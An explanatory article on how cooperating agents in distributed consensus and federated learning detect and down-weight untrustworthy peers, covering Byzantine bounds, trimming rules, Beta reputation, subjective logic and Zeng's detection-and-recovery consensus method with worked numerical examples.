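# Reputation and stochastic trust: how cooperating agents detect untrustworthy peers in federated learning and distributed control

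## What is a trust score, and why would cooperating machines need one?

In many engineered systems, machines share a task and depend on one another's messages. Drones in formation agree on a direction, sensors agree on a temperature, and phones jointly train the model that predicts the next word on their keyboards. A broken or hijacked machine can send false messages, and the others often cannot check them directly. A trust score is a number that a machine, or a server coordinating several machines, keeps about a peer and uses to weight or reject that peer's messages.

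In the literature, an agent is any robot, controller, device or program that exchanges messages with others to do a shared task. An agent that follows the agreed protocol is legitimate, and one that departs from it is malicious, whether through breakdown or sabotage. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) defines a malicious agent as one that at some point fails to follow the update rule.

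### How one liar moves an average

Take five robots, each within radio range of the other four, with headings of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 degrees. If every robot replaces its heading with the average of all five, they all hold 25 after one round. Where robots hear only some of the others, the same procedure takes many rounds. Its name is consensus: agents repeatedly average their neighbours' values until all hold the same value. In symbols, agent i computes

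xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢᵢ(t)·xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t)·xⱼ(t),

where xⱼ(t) is the value that neighbour j reports at step t, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1.

If the robot at 25 degrees turns malicious and reports 90 in every round, the other four compute (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 90)/5 = 38, then 48.4, then 56.7. Each round closes a fifth of their remaining gap to 90, and after twenty rounds all four point within one degree of it. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, prove that a single misbehaving agent can steer such a network to any value by keeping its own value constant.

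The second setting, federated learning, uses a central server. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for phones and tablets. Each device (a client) trains the shared model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting update. The server averages the updates, weighting each client in proportion to its number of training examples.

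Suppose ten phones with equal amounts of data each send a server an update for one of a model's parameters, and the server averages them. Nine legitimate phones send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. An attacker who controls the tenth phone and wants an average of −5 sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server uses, one attacker who knows the other updates can make the weighted sum equal any vector. They add that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would need to know which worker was the attacker, which is what trust scores try to determine.

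Trust scores reduce privacy. McMahan and colleagues point out that plain averaging doesn't require the server to know which phone sent which update, so updates could travel through an anonymising network such as Tor. A server that keeps a record of each client can't use this option, at least in its simple form.

A Byzantine agent may misbehave in any way, including telling one neighbour 10 and another 90. The word comes from a puzzle that Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) posed, in which a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants. Some of the officers may be traitors, but all the loyal lieutenants must still obey the same order. Usage varies between fields. For example, *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) reserves "malicious" for an agent that broadcasts the same false value to all its neighbours, which it treats as a weaker kind of Byzantine agent.

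An attacker can also use one machine to forge many identities, which Douceur named a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack*. An adversary who registers eleven fake phones alongside ten real ones controls a majority of the clients without breaking into any real phone. Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, this forgery is always possible except under conditions that large systems cannot meet, such as every machine having nearly the same resources and all machines validating every identity at the same time.

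### The limit for methods that see only the data

If agents have nothing to go on except the messages themselves, there is a hard ceiling on the number of liars they can withstand. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that guaranteed agreement is possible if and only if the malicious agents number fewer than half the network's connectivity and fewer than a third of all agents. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. (Where everyone hears everyone no removal does so, and the convention is to count one less than the number of agents.)

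When all five robots communicate directly with each other, their network has a connectivity of four, so both conditions allow one liar. If the same five form a ring, where each exchanges messages only with its two neighbors, the connectivity drops to two. The number of liars must be less than half the connectivity, and half of two is one, so no protocol can guarantee agreement against even a single Byzantine robot.

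The possibility half of the result follows from counting paths. Let t be the maximum number of malicious agents. If the connectivity is at least 2t + 1, any two agents have at least 2t + 1 paths between them that share no intermediate agent, and a legitimate sender can send a copy of its value along each. The malicious agents can corrupt at most t copies, so at least t + 1 arrive intact. The receiver accepts a value only if it arrives on at least t + 1 of these paths, which a forged value cannot do.

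With connectivity 2t, an agent cannot always tell which relayed value is true. Dolev's smallest case has four agents, of which x and y can communicate only through u and w. Suppose u relays that y's value is 20 and w relays that it is 70. The evidence for each value is equally good, so x cannot tell which agent is lying. The same thing happens in a larger network when 2t agents separate one side from the other and t of them are malicious.

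The condition on a third of the agents deals with agents that tell different peers different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that tolerating n faulty processors takes 3n + 1 processors in general, but only 2n + 1 if messages carry digital signatures, which stop a relay from altering what it passes on. Yemini and colleagues quote only the connectivity condition as the classical result, and that condition matters most for trust scores.

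Dolev also explains why such methods need to assume a limit on the number of liars. If a robot receives a message from a peer that contradicts what everyone else reports, the peer may well be lying. But the robot and this peer could also be the only two legitimate agents in the system, and nothing in the messages rules that out. Collusion accounts for much of the difficulty. Pasqualetti and colleagues find that identifying k faulty agents that act independently generally takes a connectivity of only k + 1, while identifying k malicious agents that coordinate takes 2k + 1.

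### Defences that keep no score

Some methods work within this limit, without assessing individual peers. The best known in distributed control is the Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. Each agent sets a fixed number F of untrustworthy neighbours to guard against. In every round, it discards the F largest and F smallest values it receives and averages the rest with its own.

With F = 1, the robot at 10 degrees receives 20, 30, 40 and 90. It drops 20 and 90 and averages 10, 30 and 40, which gives 26.7. The other three legitimate robots move to 30 at once, and the first one joins them over further rounds. The liar no longer drags the group to 90, but the group still settles at 30 rather than 25, the average of the legitimate headings. This is normal for W-MSR, which *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes as guaranteeing agreement on some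 value between the lowest and highest starting values.

The larger drawback of W-MSR is the kind of network it requires. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, call a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. W-MSR succeeds against F liars in each neighbourhood if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, which is a stricter requirement than connectivity. For example, suppose six robots form two triangles, and each robot also hears one partner in the other triangle. One triangle starts at 10 degrees and the other at 50. With F = 1, every robot discards its partner's value as extreme, so the two triangles stay at 10 and 50 forever. This happens even though no robot is lying and the network's connectivity of three is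 enough to tolerate one liar under Dolev's limit.

Despite this possible failure, W-MSR is useful because each agent only has to sort and average the values its neighbours send. The methods that work right up to the connectivity limit require each agent to know the entire network and to have strong computing and storage capabilities, according to *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011). *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) also supports W-MSR's theory by proving a closely related condition for networks with at most F malicious agents in total, using Coq, a program that checks each logical step.

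Whether the extra density is a serious burden depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues show that in several standard models of random networks, highly connected networks are usually also robust, so the two triangles are something of an exception. They also show that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for r of 2 or more, so no efficient general test is known. A moving robot team would have to maintain a property that it cannot easily check. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, add that large teams may not be dense enough, and that a wrong guess at the number of malicious robots can degrade the result or prevent agreement.

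Federated learning has several rules that closely resemble W-MSR. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two that treat each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. For the ten phones above, the median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is 0.975, whether the tenth phone sends −59 or −1,000,000. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, compares whole updates instead and picks the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

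All of these discard good data along with bad. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies collaborations among a few hospitals, describes a trimmed mean that drops the f highest and f lowest of n values and averages the remaining n − 2f. With ten phones, four of which may send false values, only two values would be left to average. Some loss is unavoidable. For a standard class of learning problems, Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the error below the order of q/√n + 1/√(nm), where m machines hold n examples each and a fraction q of the machines is Byzantine. Adding machines shrinks only the second term.

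A legitimate majority is essential here. As long as more than half the values are legitimate, the median lies between two legitimate values, whatever the others are. If six of the ten phones send −59, the median is −59. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the majority must hold in each round, among the clients that actually take part. Suppose 20 of 100 phones are malicious and the server draws ten at random for each round. About one round in forty will, by chance, include at least five malicious phones. One such round need not ruin the model, since the damage depends on what the attackers send, but training runs for many rounds.

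### Reputation and stochastic trust

W-MSR, medians and trimmed means use only current values, not past ones. A phone that sends 0.8 every round while the others average 1.0 never looks extreme, but it can pull the model slightly in the same direction each time. Yin and colleagues warn that such moderate lies are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. A record of past behaviour gives a server some chance of detecting the pattern. For this reason, *Degeneracy-Aware Resilient Resource Allocation in Cell-Free Cache-Aided MU-MIMO Networks* (2026), a proposal for wireless networks, uses trimming to remove large deviations and lowers trust scores to deal with small, persistent ones.

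The two main families of trust scores differ in the evidence they use. A reputation is a score built from a peer's past behaviour, judged against a model of correct conduct or against what other peers do. Comparing peers does not by itself remove the need for a legitimate majority. *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications* (2021), for instance, assumes that more than half of each legitimate agent's neighbours are legitimate.

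The other family of methods uses information beyond the transmitted values. In stochastic trust, each message arrives with a trust observation, written α, a random number between 0 and 1 that tends to be high on a legitimate link and low on a compromised one. It often comes from the radio signal, for example from its direction of arrival. A single observation may be wrong, so agents accumulate many. In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025) contrast this side information with trimming methods, which use only transmitted values and therefore need well-connected networks and a bounded number of attackers. Dolev's proof does not cover agents with such side information, and Yemini and colleagues use trust observations to reach agreement even when the number of malicious agents exceeds half the network's connectivity.

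### Authentication, detection and resilience

Discussions of trust often confuse authentication, detection and resilience. Authentication establishes who sent a message, detection establishes whether the sender is misbehaving, and resilience means that the system as a whole still completes its task under attack. In *How Physicality Enables Trust*, a survey of security for networked physical machines, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) write that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". They also distinguish security, the ability to detect or prevent an attack, from resilience, the ability to overcome one.

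The five robots show that achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The malicious robot may sign every message with a valid key, so authentication succeeds even though its heading of 90 is false. Valid keys also don't prove that two keys belong to two machines, which is the gap that a Sybil attack exploits. With W-MSR, the other four robots reach a tolerable heading without identifying the malicious one, so they have resilience without detection. The reverse can also happen. If the four identify the malicious robot only after twenty rounds of plain averaging, they know which robot to exclude, but their headings are already moving toward 90 degrees. Excluding it then does not bring them back to 25 unless they kept their original headings and start again.

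## How does a peer's record become a score?

In most reputation schemes, an agent or server records each of a peer's actions as good or bad, and a formula turns that record into a score. The most widely used formula is the Beta reputation. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) lists online auctions, file sharing, message routing and multiplayer games among the uses of such models. Several federated learning schemes now use the same formula.

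### The Beta reputation

The Beta reputation treats a peer like a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. In each round, the peer behaves well with probability p, and its score is an estimate of p.

Before any evidence arrives, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If p were known, a particular sequence of g good and b bad outcomes would have probability pᵍ(1−p)ᵇ. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each p after seeing that sequence is proportional to the same expression, which gives the Beta distribution with parameters g + 1 and b + 1. The score is the mean of this distribution:

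score = ∫ p·pᵍ(1−p)ᵇ dp / ∫ pᵍ(1−p)ᵇ dp = (g + 1)/(g + b + 2).

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the last step follows from the standard result ∫ pᵐ(1−p)ⁿ dp = m!·n!/(m + n + 1)!.

Jøsang and Ismail proposed this score for online markets in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). In effect, it adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one to every peer's record. A peer with 8 good and 2 bad outcomes therefore scores 9/12 = 0.75, slightly less than its raw success rate of 0.8, and a peer with no record scores 0.5. A half-satisfactory transaction adds 0.5 to both the good and bad counts, and a valuable transaction can count more than a trivial one.

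Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, gives a more general version, (g + C·a)/(g + b + C), where a is a newcomer's score and C is the weight of that starting value, normally 2. He suggests using the community's average score for a. If that average is 0.9, a newcomer starts at 0.9, and a single bad outcome lowers the score to 1.8/3 = 0.6.

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A peer with one good outcome and no bad ones scores 0.67, and a peer with 10 good and 4 bad scores 0.69, but the standard deviation of the Beta distribution is 0.24 for the first and 0.11 for the second. Hang, Wang and Singh, in *An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation*, compare 1 success in 2 interactions with 100 in 200. Both give 0.5, which is why some trust models add a separate measure of certainty.

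### Forgetting old evidence

A robot that has behaved well for months can be hijacked overnight, whereas the coin's bias never changes. The usual remedy is to multiply both counts by a factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome, so an outcome from n rounds ago counts for λⁿ. With λ = 0.9 and one outcome per round, the total weight of the record cannot exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the effective memory is about ten rounds. A memory of m rounds requires λ = 1 − 1/m.

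Jøsang and Ismail test the effect of forgetting with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score falls back to 0.5 only after all 25 bad outcomes, but with a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after the seventh.

This speed also lowers the highest score a peer can reach. At λ = 0.9 even a flawless peer can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92, and at λ = 0.5 it can't score above 0.75. ElSalamouny and colleagues prove that forgetting limits certainty too. With λ = 0.9, an agent never becomes more certain about a peer than it would be after ten observations without forgetting. They also show how a short memory makes the score overreact to a bad outcome. After five good outcomes and then one bad one, the ordinary Beta score is 0.75, but with λ = 0.5 it is just under 0.5. The lower score may be the better prediction if peers switch between good and bad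 states, but otherwise forgetting discards useful evidence. In 2009 ElSalamouny and colleagues knew of no established way to choose the factor. An attacker can also exploit forgetting by behaving well until its offences fade.

A simpler alternative is the exponential moving average, which keeps one number instead of two counts:

new score = λ·(old score) + (1 − λ)·(latest outcome),

where the outcome is 1 if good and 0 if bad. A peer with a score of 1.0 and λ = 0.9 drops to 0.9 after one bad round and 0.81 after two. It needs 12 bad rounds in a row to fall below 0.3, since 0.9¹¹ is 0.31 and 0.9¹² is 0.28.

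The moving average and the Beta score are closely related. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a federated learning system without a central server, uses a Beta score with λ = 0.95 that also discounts the two imaginary starting outcomes. The sum of the counts starts at 2 and levels off at 20, after which the score behaves exactly like a moving average. But one good round raises a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.67, while a moving average with the same factor would raise it only to 0.525.

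Keeping two counts also lets the system measure uncertainty, as 1 divided by their sum. Jia and colleagues bar any node from sensitive operations while its uncertainty is above 0.1, so a newcomer needs 12 recorded outcomes to qualify. If λ were 0.9, the sum would approach 10 but never reach it, and the rule would exclude every newcomer permanently.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, builds uncertainty into the score itself. It describes a peer with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the peer is reliable, disbelief, and uncertainty. They come from the same counts:

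- belief = g/(g + b + 2)
- disbelief = b/(g + b + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(g + b + 2)

To get a single score, an agent adds a share of the uncertainty, normally half, to the belief. This reproduces the Beta score exactly.

| Good | Bad | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
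| 10 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.69 |

Some schemes use the same terms but calculate them differently. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) sets uncertainty equal to the share of data packets that the radio link loses, and divides the rest between belief and disbelief in proportion to good and bad outcomes. If the link loses no packets, a worker with one good outcome and no bad ones therefore gets a belief of 1, the same as a worker with a thousand good outcomes and no bad ones. The scheme accounts for the number of interactions separately, by giving more weight to the opinions of servers that have dealt with a worker often.

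### Ratings from other peers

An agent that has rarely met a peer can ask others about it. Their reports are only as good as the agents that send them, so subjective logic discounts each report by the rater's own credibility. If an agent's opinion of the rater has belief b₁, disbelief d₁ and uncertainty u₁, and the rater's opinion of the peer has b₂, d₂ and u₂, the discounted opinion is

belief = b₁b₂, disbelief = b₁d₂, uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂.

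Suppose a rater has given 8 good and 2 bad reports, and now says that a peer has 10 good and 4 bad outcomes. Using the values in the table, the discounted opinion has a belief of 0.417, a disbelief of 0.167 and an uncertainty of 0.417. This converts back to 2 good outcomes and 0.8 bad ones, so the rater's 14 observations count as 2.8. The agent adds these counts to its own. If it has seen the peer behave well once, it now holds 3 good and 0.8 bad outcomes, for a score of 0.69.

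When an agent disbelieves a rater, that disbelief becomes uncertainty about the peer, so a known liar's report has almost no effect, whether it is positive or negative. The agent could instead conclude the opposite of what the liar reports, but Jøsang notes that this quickly leads to several levels of deception, and few researchers have pursued the approach.

Jøsang also separates trust in a peer's work from trust in its advice. A friend who is hopeless at repairing cars may still know an excellent mechanic. A robot with an accurate sensor can send false ratings of its neighbours, so its sensor record shouldn't determine how much other robots trust its ratings. He adds that raters should pass on only what they have observed themselves. Otherwise an agent can receive the same observation by several paths and count it each time.

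Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* that ignoring ratings because they disagree with an agent's existing beliefs is confirmation bias. In their simulation, a user rejects any rating that its current beliefs make less than 5% likely. With probability 1/36, the first two ratings give the same wrong value. The user then tends to reject correct ratings, and its error grows exponentially as more ratings arrive. On average, a user who filters ratings this way earns less than one who accepts every rating, but much more than one who ignores all ratings.

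Their argument assumes that raters do not collude, which is a lot to assume in a system under attack. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other.

### Three uses of a score

The simplest way for an agent or server to use a score is to ignore every peer below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much honest peers differ from one another. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) simulates 100 clients that learn to recognise handwritten digits, ten of which misreport their computing power or add more privacy noise than agreed. When all clients hold similar data, every threshold from 0.10 to 0.35 removes only the ten dishonest clients. When their data differ, a threshold of 0.05 removes no honest clients but misses an average of 1.6 dishonest ones.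 Raising it to 0.10 catches all ten but also removes an average of 3.8 honest ones.

Alternatively, a server can keep every peer and use the score as a weight in the average. Jia and colleagues multiply each node's share of the training data by its score, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This reduces the effect of a wrong score, but malicious peers keep some influence. In the earlier example of ten phones, one attacker's −59 pulled the average from 1.0 to −5. If the nine legitimate phones have scores of 0.85 and the attacker 0.40, the average is (9 × 0.85 − 0.40 × 59)/8.05, or about −2. The attacker can restore −5 by sending −120 instead. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that only a weight of zero would prevent this. Weighting therefore works only if something else limits the size of updates or attackers do not exaggerate theirs.

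A score can also guide the choice of partners before work begins. OpenCLAW-Nexus ranks candidates for each training round by a sum in which hardware counts for 40%, spare capacity 20%, network delay 10% and reputation 30%. Jia and colleagues tested this with 200 candidates, a fifth of them unreliable. Rounds succeeded 91.9% of the time, compared with 71.8% when the system chose nodes at random and about 83% when it considered only their capabilities. A reputation score of 0.85 rather than 0.40 adds only 0.135 to a candidate's total, so an unreliable node can make up the difference with better hardware. A larger weight for reputation did worse in their tests because it penalised newcomers too heavily.

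Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, use a score to decide whether to cooperate with a partner at all. Their agents all estimate the same unknown quantities and meet in random pairs. Sending an estimate has a cost, so a selfish agent with no memory never sends one, even though both would gain by sharing. With a moving average of how often each partner has shared, an agent sends its estimate only if

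benefit/cost > χ/θ,

where θ is the partner's score, the benefit is what the agent expects to gain from the partner's estimate, and χ depends on λ and on how much the agent values the future. If λ is 0.9 and the agent values each future step at 0.9 of the one before, χ is about 2.1. The benefit must then be 2.1 times the cost when the partner has a perfect score, and 7.5 times the cost when the score is 0.28.

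As the score approaches zero, the required benefit grows without limit, so two agents that had stopped sharing for long enough would never start again. Yu and colleagues prevent this with a floor, a small positive minimum score. With a floor of 0.05, the required benefit never exceeds about 42 times the cost. An agent whose own estimate is poor enough may still find sharing worthwhile, and sharing once raises its score with the partner from 0.05 to 0.145.

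### Where the verdicts come from

None of these formulas checks whether the outcomes in the record deserve the labels "good" and "bad". If a fraction η of the verdicts are wrong, a peer that truly behaves well with probability p receives a good verdict with probability

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + p(1 − 2η).

An error rate of η therefore multiplies the gap between honest and malicious peers by 1 − 2η. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, at least three evaluators test whether each update improves the model's accuracy on public examples, and the majority decides. Jia and colleagues put the error rate at no more than 17%, which would leave about two thirds of the gap. In their deployment, honest and unreliable nodes separated clearly after about 50 rounds. At an error rate of one half, there is no gap, however long the record.

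The calculation also assumes that errors are equally common for all peers. But an honest phone whose owner writes in an unusual dialect may fail a test that most phones pass. Its low score would then come from a long, consistent record of wrong verdicts.

Designers also differ in what they count as bad. Kang and colleagues rate workers using separate programs that detect poisoned updates and a check on whether each worker spent enough time training. They give bad marks to lazy workers and those with poor data as well as to attackers, so a low score need not indicate malice. Yu and colleagues count an outcome as good whenever a partner sends its estimate, so an agent that always sent false estimates would keep a perfect score.

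## How does a controller check its neighbours against a model of correct behaviour?

Verdicts are easiest to justify when every agent follows a known procedure. If robots average their headings, for example, each one can use the averaging rule to calculate what its neighbours should report next. This description of correct behaviour is called the nominal model, and the difference between a peer's report and the model's prediction is the residual. In the earlier example of five robots, every robot should hold 38 degrees after the first round of averaging, so a robot that reports 90 degrees has a residual of 52 degrees.

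### Detection, mitigation, identification and update

Wente Zeng and Mo-Yuen Chow of North Carolina State University developed a consensus algorithm based on this comparison. Zeng (2013), in *Secure Distributed Control Methodologies with Built-in Defense in Distributed Networked Control Systems*, describes four phases that each agent runs at every step. Their laboratory, ADAC, also lists two 2014 journal articles on the work.

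In the detection phase, each agent listens to its neighbours' radio transmissions and repeats their calculations. Agent i computes the value rⱼ[k] that neighbour j should hold at step k, and compares it with the value zⱼ[k] that j actually sends. If

|rⱼ[k] − zⱼ[k]| ≤ ε(k, d),

agent i adds one to Gᵢⱼ, its count of correct reports from j. The threshold ε may vary with the step k and the disturbance d, such as wind, so that ordinary errors don't count against an honest neighbour.

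The mitigation phase turns this count into a score with the Beta formula:

repᵢⱼ[k] = (Gᵢⱼ[k] + 1)/(k + 2).

Zeng also includes a coefficient that makes the score move faster or slower.

In the identification phase, agent i stops using any neighbour whose score falls below a threshold, which is 0.3 in Zeng's simulations. A timeout can let the neighbour back in later, in case the accusation was false or the fault has cleared.

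Finally, in the update phase, agent i averages the remaining values, using the scores as weights:

zᵢ[k+1] = Σⱼ dᵢⱼ[k]·zⱼ[k], where dᵢⱼ[k] = repᵢⱼ[k]/Σₕ repᵢₕ[k].

Suppose the liar among the five robots reports 90 in every round. This example leaves out Zeng's coefficient, and each robot gives its own value the same score as an honest neighbour's. All scores start at 0.5, so the first average is 38. In the second round, the liar's score falls to 1/3, while the honest robots' scores rise to 2/3. The liar's weight drops from a fifth to a ninth, and the honest robots move to 43.8 instead of the 48.4 that plain averaging would give. After another false report, the liar's score falls to 1/4, and the others exclude it.

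The lower weight slows the liar down and also helps the checks keep detecting it. Under plain averaging, the residual of a robot that keeps reporting 90 shrinks by a fifth each round as the others move towards it. With a threshold of 5 degrees, the liar would fail only 11 checks and then start to pass, because the group would nearly agree with it by then.

Two false reports are enough here because the neighbour that sent them had not passed any earlier checks. If it had first passed 100 checks, it would have to fail 235 in a row before its score fell below 0.3. Zeng's coefficient can shorten this delay, but a score that reacts faster also makes false accusations more likely.

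To repeat neighbour j's calculation, agent i needs every value that j received and every weight that j applied. If j also receives values from a robot whose messages i can't receive, or has lowered a weight because of its own reputation table, i's prediction will be wrong even though j is honest. The threshold has to be high enough to tolerate such errors, which also lets a dishonest neighbour deviate further from the correct value without being detected.

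### Repairing the damage after exclusion

Excluding the liar leaves the honest robots at 43.8 degrees, although their original headings average 25 degrees. If one robot is a leader with a fixed target, the followers converge on the leader and this error disappears. A leaderless group has no fixed target to correct the error, so Zeng adds a recovery phase with two options.

In rollback recovery, agents exclude the culprit and then return to a state they saved before the attack. The four honest robots go back to 10, 20, 30 and 40, and this time they average to 25. Rollback suits sensors and computers, whose stored values are easy to reset. Zeng tests it with eight temperature sensors, two of them faulty. The six good readings average 30 °C. Without rollback, the group settles at 32.9 °C when the two bad sensors get stuck and at 35.8 °C when they inject false data. With rollback, it returns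 to 30 °C in both cases.

A robot that has driven across a room can't reset its position. Under excitation recovery, each agent instead keeps a running total of how far each neighbour has pulled it. If agents start recording at step k₁ and exclude neighbour j at step k₂, agent i applies a correction between steps k₂ and k₃ that adds up to

Σ u_rec(k) = Σ dᵢⱼ(k)·[xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)],

where the sum on the right runs from k₁ to k₂. In the example, the liar pulled the robot that started at 10 by 16 degrees in the first round and 5.8 in the second. Subtracting both moves it from 43.8 to 22. The other three move to 24, 26 and 28, and the four then average to 25.

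If recording starts at step zero, the group recovers the exact average of the honest agents' starting values. If it starts only when the neighbour turns bad, the neighbour's earlier, honest contribution stays in the result. Zeng considers recording from the start wasteful, although an agent needs only one running total per neighbour.

### When the honest agents converge

Zeng proves that the honest agents reach agreement if there are fewer misbehaving agents than the network's connectivity. If the connectivity is m, the honest agents stay connected after excluding any m − 1 others. Every remaining neighbour scores above the threshold and so keeps at least a minimum weight. Known results on repeated averaging then guarantee agreement.

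This is about twice as many misbehaving agents as Dolev's limit allows, but it rests on stronger assumptions. Agents can overhear their neighbours' inputs, each misbehaving agent broadcasts the same value to everyone, and misbehaving agents don't collude. Zeng leaves collusion to future work. An accomplice that the checking agent can't overhear could, for instance, supply an input that makes a false report look correct. The bound agrees with Pasqualetti and colleagues' result for faulty agents that act independently.

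The proof also assumes that agents exclude the right neighbours. If a noisy model leads them to exclude honest ones, the network can become disconnected with fewer attackers than the bound allows. Other reputation methods have a similar gap. For example, *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications* leaves open whether its agents can wrongly classify a neighbour as attacked.

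Zeng's main simulation has six robots that try to line up with a leader while one or two of them stop updating or inject false data. Only the leader reaches the right position under ordinary consensus, but all the honest robots do with the four phases, both when robot 5 misbehaves and when robots 2 and 5 do. When robot 4 fails, however, excluding it splits the network and the rest never agree. The network's connectivity is therefore only one, so the theorem gives no guarantee against even a single bad robot, and the successful runs depended on where the bad robots were.

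In a leaderless simulation, all six robots are connected to one another and start at positions 120, 0, 80, 10, 100 and 50. The robot that starts at 100 breaks down at step 5, and the others exclude it at step 30. With excitation recovery from step 30 to step 35, the five honest robots meet at 52, the average of their starting positions. Without recovery, the faulty robot pulls the group away from that target.

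Zeng then repeated the leader-follower task with six small vehicles built from Lego Mindstorms parts, which exchanged data over Bluetooth while eight infrared cameras tracked their positions. The honest vehicles reached the target in all four scenarios, which combined one or two bad vehicles with either type of misbehaviour. The experiments show that the method works on real hardware, but Zeng doesn't report how often it flags honest vehicles as bad.

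### Commands that arrive over corrupted channels

A controller can also keep scores for the channels that carry its commands. Sundaram, Chang and colleagues (2011), in *Reputation-Based Networked Control with Data-Corrupting Channels*, study an unstable machine whose state x quadruples at every step unless a command cancels it:

x[k+1] = 4x[k] + u[k].

The right command is u = −4x, which returns the state to zero. If the network loses the command, the state quadruples and its square grows 16-fold. With a loss rate of 5%, the expected square is multiplied by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 at each step, which is below 1, so the system is stable on average.

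If an attacker may be altering commands, a standard defence is to send each command over three independent channels and use the value that at least two deliver. This works with one corrupt channel if no packets are lost. But if each channel loses 5% of its packets and one always delivers false commands, the actuator gets two matching commands only when both uncorrupted packets arrive. This fails 9.75% of the time, and 0.0975 × 16 = 1.56, which is above 1, so the machine becomes unstable. Majority voting here does worse than a single uncorrupted channel, which fails only 5% of the time.

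Cryptography doesn't solve this problem because, as Sundaram and colleagues point out, an actuator that detects a corrupted packet still doesn't know which command to apply. More channels would help, but reputation can achieve the same result with three. The simplest version of their reputation scheme gives a channel a score of 1 after another channel has confirmed one of its commands, and a permanent score of 0 once two matching commands contradict it. When a trusted channel and a blacklisted one disagree, the actuator follows the trusted one.

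Once the actuator has blacklisted the liar and trusts the other two channels, it lacks a full command only when at least two of the three packets are lost. This happens in 0.725% of steps, and 0.00725 × 16 = 0.116, which is well within the stable range. Majority voting needs a fourth channel to reach the same figure. The actuator should identify a constant liar quickly, since all three packets arrive in 86% of steps.

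A channel could build up a good score and then lie. To limit the damage, each packet also carries a backup command with a fixed maximum size. The actuator uses the backup when only one trusted channel delivers a packet or when two trusted channels disagree. If C is the probability of applying a correct full command, E the probability of applying a false backup, and λ the factor by which the uncontrolled state grows, the system is stable on average if

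(1 − C + E)·λ² < 1.

This formula applies when the actuator can influence every part of the state independently. Each false command cancels the benefit of one correct command.

Sundaram and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination of loss rate and falsification rate. Reputation always raised the probability of a correct command, though the advantage shrank as losses increased. False backups reached the machine in fewer than one step in 10,000. These results assume that the same channel is corrupt throughout. If a different channel were corrupt at each step, majority voting would work as before because it has no memory, but the blacklist could eventually include all three channels.

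### Bayesian tests in predictive control

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of its system to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed period. It carries out only the first action, then measures the result and plans again. In the distributed version, each part of a large system has its own controller, and the controllers negotiate where their plans affect one another. *Scenario-based defense mechanism against vulnerabilities in Lagrange-based DMPC* (Maestre, Velarde and colleagues, 2021) describes a common method based on prices. Suppose that at the current price one controller plans to buy 5 units of power and its neighbour plans to sell 3. The controllers keep raising the price and planning again until the two amounts match.

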